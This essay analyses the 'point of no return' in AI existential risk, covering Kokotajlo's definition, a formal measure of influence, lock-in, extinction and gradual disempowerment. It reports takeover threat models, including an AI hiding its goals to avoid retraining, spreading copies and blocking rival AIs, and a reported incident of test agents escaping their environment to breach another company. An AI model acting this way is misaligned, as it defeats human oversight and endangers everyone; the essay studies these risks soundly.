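# The point of no return in AI risk, and whether individual actions can still matter

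## The question and the ideas it needs

In the debate about risks from artificial intelligence (AI), a *point of no return* is a time after which a given group has lost most of its ability to change a given outcome with the actions open to it. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has defined it roughly this way. Interest in the idea comes mostly from people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and have to decide what to do about it. The usual options are to change careers, donate, protest or resign. Each requires some sacrifice, and it is unclear whether any of them can still change anything.

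People made such choices in public in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned in September and accused both of "gambling with our lives", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* adds that he left two months before his company shares were due to vest. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that about 150 people protested in San Francisco on 14 November, calling for a treaty between the United States and China against the most advanced AI. A student there admitted that the movement might sound like a whisper but argued that many people whispering together make a lot of noise, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*. Five days later, at the summit the protesters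 had in mind, President Trump opposed global rules for AI while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Dying with whimsy*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who claims no position of influence, expresses the same worry in personal terms. It asks what to do with about two years left, after which "either you die, or actions will become insignificant".

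### What the catastrophe would be

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of some other loss so severe that humanity never recovers. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, used similar terms when he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). The words in brackets matter because, on most accounts, a future in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens to them would also be an existential catastrophe.

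Most of the scenarios involve *superintelligence*, which CBS News defines as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The definition comes from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of such systems. *Alignment* is the attempt to make an AI system do what its builders intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. If alignment fails, people fear an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain decisive control over events against the wishes of the people who used to have it. This could happen by force, by hacking or by a slow accumulation of money and positions. Successful alignment would not remove every danger. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI and now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out in the same CBS News report that obedient superintelligences would give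 enormous power to the few people they obeyed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest and most pessimistic organisations in the field, argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, that present methods are very likely to give it the wrong ones, and that such a powerful system with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) therefore predicts human extinction as the expected result if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current techniques. It also argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe, so MIRI is not claiming that the point of no return has passed. Many people reject the premises. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that current systems are nowhere near general human ability, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has called talk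 of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*.

The question is pressing in late 2026 because warnings now come from inside the companies, and some include dates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and conceded that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, says that what humanity does over the next year will have great consequences, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives the US Congress "maybe a year" (both quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). In July, AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 21 November, hundreds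 of people marched in London with placards calling AI an extinction threat (News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns*, 2026). One marcher quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* said superintelligence might be one or two years away. The security experts consulted for Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) were calmer, and thought the incidents on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic. But anyone who thinks the shorter timelines are even moderately likely cannot put the decision off for long.

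### Three questions in one

"Nothing I do will make any difference" can express at least three different thoughts, and people often pass from one to another without noticing.

Sometimes it means that it is too late, or soon will be, for action to make a difference. Evidence for or against this claim concerns the means of stopping or steering AI that still exist. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, offers such evidence in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026). He observes that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and that they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and are housed in buildings at known locations. He thinks the US government would have little difficulty stopping the race if it made the matter its top priority. If he is right, the US government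 has not passed the point of no return, even if others have.

At other times the sentence means "I am too small". An older forum post, *How can average people contribute to AI safety?*, describes a worst case in which ordinary people are "merely spectators", but rejects it as too pessimistic. Wiblin argues that each person has a modest effect and that the public as a whole has an enormous one, probably larger than that of the AI companies. That is a good reply to someone who thinks the public is powerless, but it does little to answer someone who wonders whether one letter to a representative matters, because each person's share of an enormous effect can be very small if many people contribute.

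The last idea is about planning, and whether a person who does not know if action can help may assume that it can and plan for that case. Boaz Barak, a professor who also works on alignment at an AI company, recommends something close to this in *You will be OK*, a post for worried young readers that he extended on 1 January 2026. He argues that if there is some probability X of doom that an individual cannot control, the individual does best to concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help* urges people concerned about AI to settle in for a long effort. A commenter on that post raises the issue more sharply, asking whether this means nobody should work on the cases in which powerful AI arrives soonest, and whether those cases "should be given up".

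Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone can believe that the decisive moment is ten years away and still think her own donation is negligible. Someone else can believe that most people lost their influence long ago but that he has a good deal left because he advises a head of government. The questions about timing and the size of one's influence are factual, though hard to answer. The question about planning is whether one may reason from a convenient assumption when those facts are out of reach, which is a matter of logic and good judgement.

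### Degrees of belief and possible worlds

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a *degree of belief*, meaning how confident he is, given what he knows, on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). It is not a measured frequency, because nobody has a record of many civilisations that built superintelligence. One way to make such a number concrete is to ask at what odds the speaker would bet. Degrees of belief should change with the evidence, and two informed people can hold different ones without either having made an error in arithmetic.

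These estimates are also easy to misread because they can cover different outcomes, periods and conditions. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, told CBS News that the probability of losing control over the next few decades is "way above 50%" if the race is completely unrestrained. Hubinger's estimate was for everyone dying within ten years, without that condition, so both figures could be reasonable. MIRI notes that Hinton has given two figures himself. He would tell governments about 10% over twenty years, but he actually puts the existential threat at more than 50%.

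A *possible world*, or simply a world, is one complete way things might be, given what we do not know. In one world, alignment turns out to be easy. In another it is hard, but a treaty allows twenty more years to work on it, and in a third it is hard and there is no treaty. A person has some degree of belief in each world, and these degrees add up to 1. Someone deciding what to do can usefully sort worlds by how her action affects the outcome. The catastrophe happens whatever she does in a *doomed* world, is avoided whatever she does in a *safe-by-default* world, and depends on what she does in a *contingent* world.

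This sorting exposes a gap in Barak's formula. He describes the fraction 1 − X as the part of the probability that the individual controls, but a good share of it may consist of worlds that go well without her help. A 30% chance of catastrophe leaves 70% for everything else, and neither number measures how much depends on one person. (Barak is mostly concerned with how to live from day to day. He himself works on reducing the risk, and he wants governments and companies to prepare for the worst.) One reader objected that people rightly attend to outcomes far less likely than not, as when they wear seatbelts and avoid cigarettes. Barak replied that he agreed wherever a person has some control. That seems right, and it shows that his advice depends mostly on control. His other reason, that things will probably go well, is not enough to support the advice by itself.

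### Expected value and making a difference

The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. It is used to compare actions whose results are uncertain. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, and a donor can lower its probability from 20% to 19.99% by paying for a project. The expected number of deaths falls from 200,000 to 199,900, so the project has an expected value of 100 lives saved. By this measure it is better than a clinic that would save 20 people for certain at the same price, even though the project will almost certainly not affect whether the disaster happens.

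People do act on chances this small without being thought foolish. Pilots, for example, rehearse for engine failures that most of them will never face, and most of us admire them for it. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", which uses this example, puts the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure at no more than about one in a million flights.

The result does not depend on the 20% in the example. If the risk had been 60% without the project and 59.99% with it, the donor would still have saved 100 lives in expectation. The result depends on the gap between the two probabilities, which is her *influence* on the outcome. This is the *counterfactual* sense of making a difference, which compares what happens if a person acts with what would have happened if she had not. A researcher who takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled may do excellent work but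 add very little in this sense.

A high risk of catastrophe does not by itself make anyone's action worthwhile, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026). Critics often compare work on AI risk to "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. Defenders of the work often answer that the chance of catastrophe is not minute. Thornley responds with a case in which God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The 50% probability of hell is no reason to pay, because the chance that this particular man can alter the toss is next to nothing.

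Thornley thinks the chance of making a difference on AI is high enough to take seriously, because the situation is unsettled and almost everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. He doesn't estimate how much influence an ordinary person could have through those connections. A commenter adds that the man in the alley can only help or do nothing, whereas work on AI may also do harm, and people in the field disagree about which projects do. The donor's calculation should include this risk. If her project has 3 chances in 10,000 of preventing the disaster and 2 in 10,000 of causing it, the net gain is the same 1 in 10,000 as before, but a small error in either number could turn it into a loss.

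### Two senses of "matter"

So far, "does it matter?" has meant "does it change the outcome, or at least its probability?" People also say an action matters when it is worth doing for some other reason. Coxon's resignation illustrates the difference. It mattered in the first sense if it made a catastrophe less likely, perhaps by influencing legislators or colleagues. But Anthropic can presumably hire someone else, and public attention is only a first step towards lower risk. None of this settles whether the resignation mattered in the second sense. One could hold that a person who believes his employer is gambling with other people's lives should leave, whether or not anyone replaces him.

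Both senses came up in a short exchange on the newsletter of Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. A reader praised her for doing what is right because it is right, whatever the results. Someone, apparently Elmore herself, replied that she considers herself a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by their consequences, and that discipline and avoiding situations that tempt people to act badly are important for getting good consequences. So an appeal to principle does not always belong to the second sense. A person who doubts her own forecasts may follow a rule because she expects it to produce better results than her calculations would.

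The second sense can include consequences too. *Dying with whimsy* recommends taking the trip, singing the karaoke and making the next few years the best ones. A good year is a real result, and it is as good in a doomed world as in a safe one, but it isn't the result the worried person was asking about. If someone asks whether a donation can still help prevent a catastrophe, telling them that giving is admirable doesn't answer the question. Confusing the two questions does harm when money or time is short, because a donor choosing between two projects needs to know which one lowers the risk more, and both gifts may be equally admirable.

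## What a point of no return is

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that people making plans should care less about the day AI systems take political control than about the point of no return, when "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That point may come years earlier. The difference matters because people often plan their careers around when they expect a takeover. Someone who expects one in fifteen years might decide there is time for a doctorate first. But a doctorate that ends five years before the takeover could still end three years after the point of no return, too late to help significantly reduce the risk.

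### Too late before any AI rules

In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a laboratory has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that has the full range of human mental abilities and, in this case, exceeds them. The laboratory still keeps it isolated from the world. But nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon have their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. They will release theirs, and only another unaligned AGI could oppose a released one. An AGI might need years to take over the world, but Kokotajlo thinks it is already too late to prevent this.

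Another example involves no superhuman system. Weak, specialised AIs have spread through the economy, and their abilities improve much faster than the techniques for making them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow AI development. The people who were worried wish they had done more research, or built a movement, while the opposition was weaker. The remaining example requires only persuasive AI, which has made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community worried about AI risk falls apart, or gets worse at seeking the truth and finding good plans.

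The boxed AGI is a more convincing case of being too late than the economic example. The people watching the AGI have no time left to act. In the economic example, political opposition to slowing down has grown, but a bad enough accident might weaken it, so we need a further argument to show that the opposition will last.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, published later the same year, added more scenarios and argued against using world economic growth to track AI progress. Growth and the point of no return both follow from advances in AI, but possibly from different advances and after different delays. Speeding up the whole economy requires designing products, testing them and building factories. An unaligned AI might only have to neutralise its opposition, which Kokotajlo described at the time as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write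 blog posts. Respectable people would already be saying that the safety measures worked, and the AI would only need to support them. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is also far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might find it well worth the money.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European conquests. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, though world output was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity and didn't accelerate until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 non-Westerners could do little about whose culture and values would dominate the world, or at least that changing this would have been much harder than in 1500. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and one problem with it is that most of the former colonies are now independent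 states. In 1700 it may well have been too late to prevent two more centuries of European rule, but evidently not permanent rule. A date for a point of no return is therefore only useful if it specifies which outcome can no longer be changed.

Kokotajlo credits the basic idea to the philosopher Toby Ord, whom he quotes as recommending a focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event. Ord's example was climate change, where the effects lag so far behind their causes that humanity could pass the point of no return long before the worst damage. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book, Ord describes humanity's potential as the set of all the futures that people could still bring about. Extinction reduces that set to one, because no humans are left to make choices.

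Ord considers humanity as a whole, whereas Kokotajlo considers a small group within it. This can matter a lot, because humanity might still have nearly all its options when the people most worried about AI no longer have any say in which one it takes. No group has any influence after extinction, so every group reaches its point of no return by then.

Kokotajlo cautioned that influence might be lost over several years, and that the loss might have already begun. He later added that nuclear war and pandemics could also make it too late, so someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should allow for those as well as AI.

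### The falling ball

In LessWrong's yearly review of older posts, one reviewer of *The date of AI Takeover* accepted its main point but was annoyed that it treated the date as a fact about the world. The reviewer's example was a one-kilogram ball in free fall. When it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what there is to stop it with. If that is a net that holds anything with a momentum below X kilogram-metres per second, the net can catch the ball for the first X/9.8 seconds, because the ball gains 9.8 of these units every second. (The reviewer wrote of force, but the arithmetic only works for momentum.) A net with a limit of 19.6 allows two seconds, and one with a limit of 49 allows five. Since the point of no return depends on the strength of the net, it would be strange to use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

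Measures to reduce AI risk also have different deadlines. Work on a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate has to begin much earlier than work on an emergency order to switch off a few data centers. Someone who says it is too late may be thinking only of the treaty, and would do better to ask when the deadline for each measure falls.

The reviewer's other complaint was that influence shrinks gradually. A historian could date a takeover because it would be a physical event, but the date of the point of no return depends on which alternative histories the historian compares. The reviewer thought the way influence really works was probably too complicated to yield one identifiable moment, and that if there were such a moment, its existence would be surprising and need explaining. Pessimists like Kokotajlo ought to think that most of the loss has already happened. Some of it happened when OpenAI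 was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener failed to drop everything to work on the alignment problem in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks did not discover natural selection.

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed about the ball. He had defined the point for a "we", meaning a group or even one person with some influence that could shrink drastically, and he thought most readers understood that such a date is meant for a particular person's or group's planning. He more firmly rejected the claim that most of the loss has already happened, which is false by definition because he measures the loss against the influence "we" have now. However much more influence people had five years earlier, the point comes when what little they have left "mostly dries up". He also offered to label the single date a toy model if the post went further in the review.

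A third participant in the discussion defended the post by comparing it to a film about an asteroid. The characters need to know whether the bomb can still go off in time, which is a different question from when the asteroid hits. The participant also pointed out that there is hardly ever a point of no return if "could" includes everything people could do in principle, since anyone could sit down at a keyboard today and type the source code of a safe superintelligence.

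I think the reviewer is right about what kind of thing the date is, but the career advice still holds, because it depends only on influence declining well before the takeover.

The objection is more serious where Kokotajlo builds other ideas on the date. In *Against GDP*, he defines the "crucial period" of AI development as the run-up to the first major potential point of no return, and judges the speed of AI progress partly by how many warnings arrive in that period. If the date varies by group and by measure, the crucial period does too.

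### A formal definition

A formal definition can make these dependencies explicit. Take a group, a good outcome (say, that no AI catastrophe occurs) and a list of the actions open to the group at time *t*. For each action, estimate the probability of the good outcome if the group takes it. The group's influence at that time is the gap between its best and its worst action:

*I*(*t*) = highest P(good outcome | action) − lowest P(good outcome | action)

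For a given threshold θ, the point of no return is the earliest time *T* such that *I*(*t*) is below θ at *T* and at every later time. For the person with the net, influence is 1 while the net can still hold the ball and 0 afterwards, so every threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same time.

An action should count as available to a group only if the group could find it and carry it out with what it knows. This rule excludes typing out the code for a safe superintelligence from scratch. It also means a group can lose influence through ignorance alone, for instance if a dangerous system hides its faults so well that its overseers have no reason to switch it off.

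The gap between the best and worst actions includes the power to do harm. Suppose a laboratory's staff cannot raise the chance of a good outcome above 10%, but could lower it to 2% by sabotage. They have eight percentage points of influence, none of which helps anyone who wants to reduce the risk. Kokotajlo's wording refers to reducing risk, so the natural comparison for his purpose is between the best action and carrying on as usual.

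The probabilities must also be someone's estimates, and they can fall either because an opportunity has been lost or because that person learns it never existed. Suppose astronomers give a rocket a 30% chance of deflecting an asteroid, then learn that the asteroid is far heavier than they had thought. Their estimate falls to zero, but an earlier launch would have failed too. Similarly, a proof that nobody can align superintelligence would sharply reduce what alignment researchers believed they could achieve, but it would not take away any opportunity they had ever had.

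The choice of threshold matters more when influence declines gradually than when it drops suddenly. If a group starts with 40 points of influence and loses half of what remains every two years, it falls to 10 points after four years, to 5 after six and to 1 after nearly eleven. Any date in that range is as good a choice as another. If its influence drops from 40 points to almost nothing on the day a system escapes, nearly every threshold gives that day. The boxed AGI resembles the sudden drop and the AI-dependent economy resembles the gradual decline, so the reviewer's doubts about a natural date apply much more strongly to the economy.

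### A legislature, a laboratory and one researcher

An invented country has the only laboratory close to building superintelligence. The legislature can pass a strict licensing law, the laboratory's staff can jointly refuse to train the system until it passes safety tests, and one researcher can work on improving the tests. By year 4, a rival laboratory abroad has caught up, so the staff's refusal achieves little, though the legislature can still support a deal with the other government. By year 8, dozens of companies in many countries can build such a system. The table gives each party's influence, in percentage points, compared with carrying on as usual.

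| | Year 0 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 40 | 25 | 3 |
| Laboratory staff | 15 | 2 | 0.5 |
| One researcher | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

With an absolute threshold of 5 points, the staff pass their point of no return between year 0 and year 4, and the legislature passes its own between year 4 and year 8. The researcher is past hers from the start, because she is one person and never has more than 0.02 points. It seems wrong to tell her she is too late, since arriving earlier would not have helped. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 points gives her a sensible date, but then the legislature is still at 300 times the threshold in year 8, after losing more than nine-tenths of its influence.

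A relative threshold avoids this. Under such a threshold, each party could pass the point when its influence falls below a tenth of what it was in year 0. The thresholds are 4 points for the legislature, 1.5 for the staff and 0.002 for the researcher, and all three parties pass the point after year 4 and by year 8. This is close to what Kokotajlo means when he measures the loss against the influence "we" have now, if "now" is year 0.

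Suppose the researcher asks again in year 8. If "now" moves with her, her new threshold is a tenth of 0.001 points, and she is above it by construction. Kokotajlo's reply does answer the charge that most of the loss lies in the past, but it also means that the answer to "is it already too late?" is no every year, however little influence she has left.

The question works better with a fixed baseline, where she asks whether she has less than a tenth of what she had in year 0. In year 8 she does, but that doesn't mean she should stop. If the bad outcome would kill eight billion people, using her remaining 0.001 percentage points would save 80,000 lives in expectation, and whether she should use them depends on what else she could do with her time. The relative measure is more useful for deciding when to act. If the figures show what the same effort achieves at each date, an hour of her work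 in year 0 does as much as four hours in year 4, so a four-year degree is worth the delay only if it makes her more than four times as effective.

### Hard cases

A later essay on LessWrong proposes two points of no return. The *hard* point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The *soft* point comes when people will not want to turn them off, perhaps because the economy, the armed forces or their romantic lives depend on them. The essay describes the soft point as about as irrecoverable as the hard one, and likely to come first.

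One reader thought the soft point had clearly passed. Another recalled that OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying customers because people liked it. But this reader placed the real point of no return later, when even the elites can no longer discover that a system is misaligned, or can no longer act on the discovery. The GPT-4o case is only modest evidence that society can't give up AI, because it involved users getting one company to reverse a decision about one product.

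Under the formal definition, the hard point makes an action unavailable to everyone. After the soft point, humanity as a whole can still switch the systems off, and its influence remains large if doing so would avert a catastrophe. But a group campaigning for a shutdown has to treat other people's attachment to AI as part of its circumstances, and that attachment may leave it with almost no influence. The soft point can therefore be a point of no return for the campaigners without being one for humanity. It is one for humanity too only if an action counts as unavailable to a group that will never bring itself to choose it.

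Another reader objected that political will is absent now but might appear later and then vanish again, so it is unclear what "no return" could mean. The author answered that the term meant an irreversible state, in which AI interests have captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern is left. The formal definition likewise requires a group's influence to stay below the threshold at every later time. If political will unexpectedly revives and restores a group's influence, the group had not passed the point, even if it believed it had.

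If plans count among the actions open to a group, then a group that can foresee a revival of its influence already has some. Suppose a group sees a 10% chance that a frightening accident will renew political interest, and expects to have 20 points of influence if that happens. It can plan today to keep a draft law ready and push for it after the accident. Compared with never pushing, this plan raises the probability of a good outcome by 2 points (10% of 20). The group therefore already has at least 2 points of influence, even if nothing it could do this week would have any effect.

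The same reasoning limits how likely a group is to recover its influence. A group with half a point of influence, counting its plans, can have at most a 5% chance of ever holding ten points again, since a higher chance would already be worth more than half a point. This assumes that the group would still exist, notice the opportunity and be able to use it. Under that assumption, nobody can consistently say that her group has almost no influence left but will probably regain a great deal.

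The point of no return can still be pushed further and further into the past. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that if AI cannot be aligned, the point of no return was 1837, and that humanity might have avoided this path if Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical general-purpose computer, had kept quiet. But Babbage could not have known that his designs bore on human extinction. Given what anyone knew in 1837, a good outcome was equally probable whether he published or kept quiet, so he had no influence to lose. In hindsight he had some, but probably not much, because others could have had the idea later.

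The regress also depends on changing the group whose influence is being measured. Babbage, Wiener and the ancient Greeks each had opportunities, but none of them belonged to the "we" that Kokotajlo had in mind. A group cannot lose influence before it exists, so the point of no return for people who began to worry about AI in 2020 depends on what they could do from then on, even if they regret what Wiener left undone in 1960.

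## What would be irreversible, and what would stay open

The claim that the risk from AI "has become irreversible" may mean that the outcome has happened and nobody can undo it, or that it hasn't happened yet but nobody can prevent it. Permanence makes a bad outcome worse, but it doesn't determine how long people have to prevent it. Death is irreversible, yet a healthy thirty-year-old can do a good deal about the probability of dying this year. Human extinction is similar for anyone who thinks it avoidable. Nobody could undo it, but it hasn't happened, and its probability can still rise or fall. An outcome can also be unavoidable without being permanent. The colonial rule in Kokotajlo's example may have been unavoidable by 1700, but it still ended.

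The term *lock-in* also needs a careful definition. *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, counts a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), prefers this to the obvious definition, a state that nobody could leave, because the obvious one omits some of the most important cases. For example, a dictator could be able to abolish his own regime but never do it.

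Lock-in in this sense depends on how much an observer could predict about the future, while a group reaches a point of no return when it can no longer change what happens. In Thornley's example, nobody can influence God's coin toss, but its result stays uncertain until the coin lands. People could likewise lose all influence over a future that is far from locked in, for instance if several AI systems were still fighting over it.

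### Extinction

People would lose many of their options well before the last person died. If AI caused the extinction, they would probably first lose the ability to switch off or correct the systems that threatened them, and later the land and energy they needed to live. Extinction might become unavoidable while a few survivors were still alive but had no access to farmland.

The deaths in a human extinction would be irreversible, but MacAskill doubts that our part of the universe would stay without a civilisation forever. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this region at around 50%. That leaves roughly a 25% chance (half of a half) that the region stays empty.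 Someone who cares only whether a civilisation exists, and thinks all civilisations equally good, should therefore value preventing extinction about a quarter as much as she would if extinction were certain to leave the region empty.

These probabilities are guesses, since only one species on Earth has ever built a civilisation and nobody has observed an alien one. The possibility that civilisation might resume without humans is also no comfort to people who want their own children to live, because human extinction would be permanent.

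### Takeover by a misaligned AI

A takeover could be permanent without killing anyone. People would probably first lose the ability to switch the AI off or retrain it, and they might not notice, because a system that expects retraining to change its goals has a reason to hide them. A system in control would then have reason to stop anyone from building a rival AI, which would deprive people of the only ally strong enough to help them. Copies of the system in many places would make it hard to destroy.

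The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to doubt that such a regime would last. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he argues that immortality alone does not keep a power's values stable. Firms, cities and nations outlive their members, but their values often change. Software can last indefinitely, but programmers keep changing it and it "consistently rots". An AI regime might therefore split into factions or produce successors with other aims.

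That would not necessarily return any power to people. Many colonies regained independence partly because their rulers depended on local workers, soldiers and taxes, but an AI with its own factories would not depend on people in this way. Hanson's argument casts more doubt on whether the AI's values would last than on whether people's loss of power would.

MacAskill adds that a takeover would probably not leave the universe empty, since the AI would build its own civilisation. So anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the very long run has to judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill expects most readers to judge it worse, but he sees no strong reason why people who can make this judgement couldn't also compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

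### Lock-in of values or power

Some people might also use AI to make their own rule permanent. Until now, rulers have died, their heirs have wanted other things, and rebels, foreign powers and new inventions have upset what they built. MacAskill argues that AGI could remove these sources of change. A country or alliance that dominated the world militarily could train an AGI to enforce a constitution permanently, and build every police and military robot to obey it. It could store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all, and occasionally reload the original to check that the AGIs in service still had the same goals after years of learning. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court has to interpret the US Constitution.

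Pressure from outside would disappear first in this scenario, because the dominant power would have no rivals. Rebellion would become hopeless once machines replaced the soldiers and police who might have refused an order. The rulers could still change their minds, but technology might prevent that too. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who never dies and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers could also edit their own minds to make their convictions immune to evidence, or design the next generation to love the regime, so that they wouldn't need to spy on anyone.

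A regime wouldn't need all these tools at the start. If a world government can secure its power for ten years, it can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and concludes that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists.

Some invented numbers show how powerful the mechanism could be. Suppose each stage is twice as long as the one before and the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each. It then has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which total more than 10,000 years. If its chance of falling also halves with each new stage, it has about an 81% chance of never falling.

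Hanson thinks this kind of lock-in requires a single power to pull far ahead of everyone else very quickly, which he doubts will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for ages would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. MacAskill's stored original partly answers Hanson's worry about drifting values, since earlier empires had no way to restore their founders. But the check works only if someone can reliably read an AGI's goals from its internal workings, which nobody can do yet.

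Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his own treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". The case for a very long lock-in is stronger than the case for an eternal one, and even a thousand-year tyranny would be bad enough to worry about.

### Whether effects wash out

A more general objection is that the effects of anything people do now will disappear over time. The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes this precise in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. An action makes a lasting difference only if the better state it brings about persists and the worse state it prevents would also have persisted. If someone saves humanity from extinction this century, the rescue stops making a difference in the year 5000 if a plague destroys humanity then, or if a new civilisation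 would have arisen by then without the rescue.

If such events happen at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the chance that the difference still matters after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). With one event every 10,000 years on average, 37% of the expected effect remains after 10,000 years, and less than 0.005% after 100,000.

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. Tarsney's models support it if we simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible assumptions that support comes only from tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

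The wash-out objection is therefore serious for arguments that rely on the next billion years. It has little force against the argument that eight billion people would die, because they would lose just as much even if a new civilisation arose a million years later. MacAskill also questions whether upheavals will continue at the past rate. He notes that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles in a slot. We can't judge this from history, because no one has yet had the means to end the upheavals.

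### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to run. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of US output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, and even a totalitarian state needs human guards, who might refuse an order.

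If AI did most work better and more cheaply, much of this protection would disappear. Workers would probably lose bargaining power early, since a strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers. As wages fell, people would lose influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as is already true in some states funded by oil. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to write the laws and explain them. Automated police and armies could then make revolt, the last resort, impossible.

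Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be prosperous but no longer steer the economy or the state, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because, for example, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to absolute disempowerment that begins with lost jobs and ends with people unable to afford to survive. On that account, much of the remedy is to manage how AI enters society and make sure people's needs are met.

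Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's loss of influence could be effectively irreversible because the losses reinforce one another. If a government replaces lost wages with a universal income funded by AI profits, people can eat, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. A country that restricts AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene now, but admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

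Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that worsens the decline but omits feedback that might slow or reverse it. People often resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom they value. Others may grow attached to AI companions and campaign on the companions' behalf, and the two sides would then fight over policy. He also thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely because the United States, the European Union and China have different institutions and AI rules.

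Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment. His objection is stronger against the claim that society will slide into it unopposed than against the claim that society couldn't recover from it. A backlash works best while governments still need people's labour, taxes and military service. Conflict might even speed up disempowerment if governments adopted more AI to defeat their rivals. The main question is whether resistance becomes effective before states can do without their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues report a stable labour share, which suggests that states' economic dependence on their citizens was still largely intact when they wrote.

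### What could still vary after control is lost

Even if an AI takeover has become unavoidable, its date might still be open. If the takeover will kill everyone, postponing it by a year would add about eight billion life-years, one for each person alive. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of achieving this would add 8,000 life-years in expectation.

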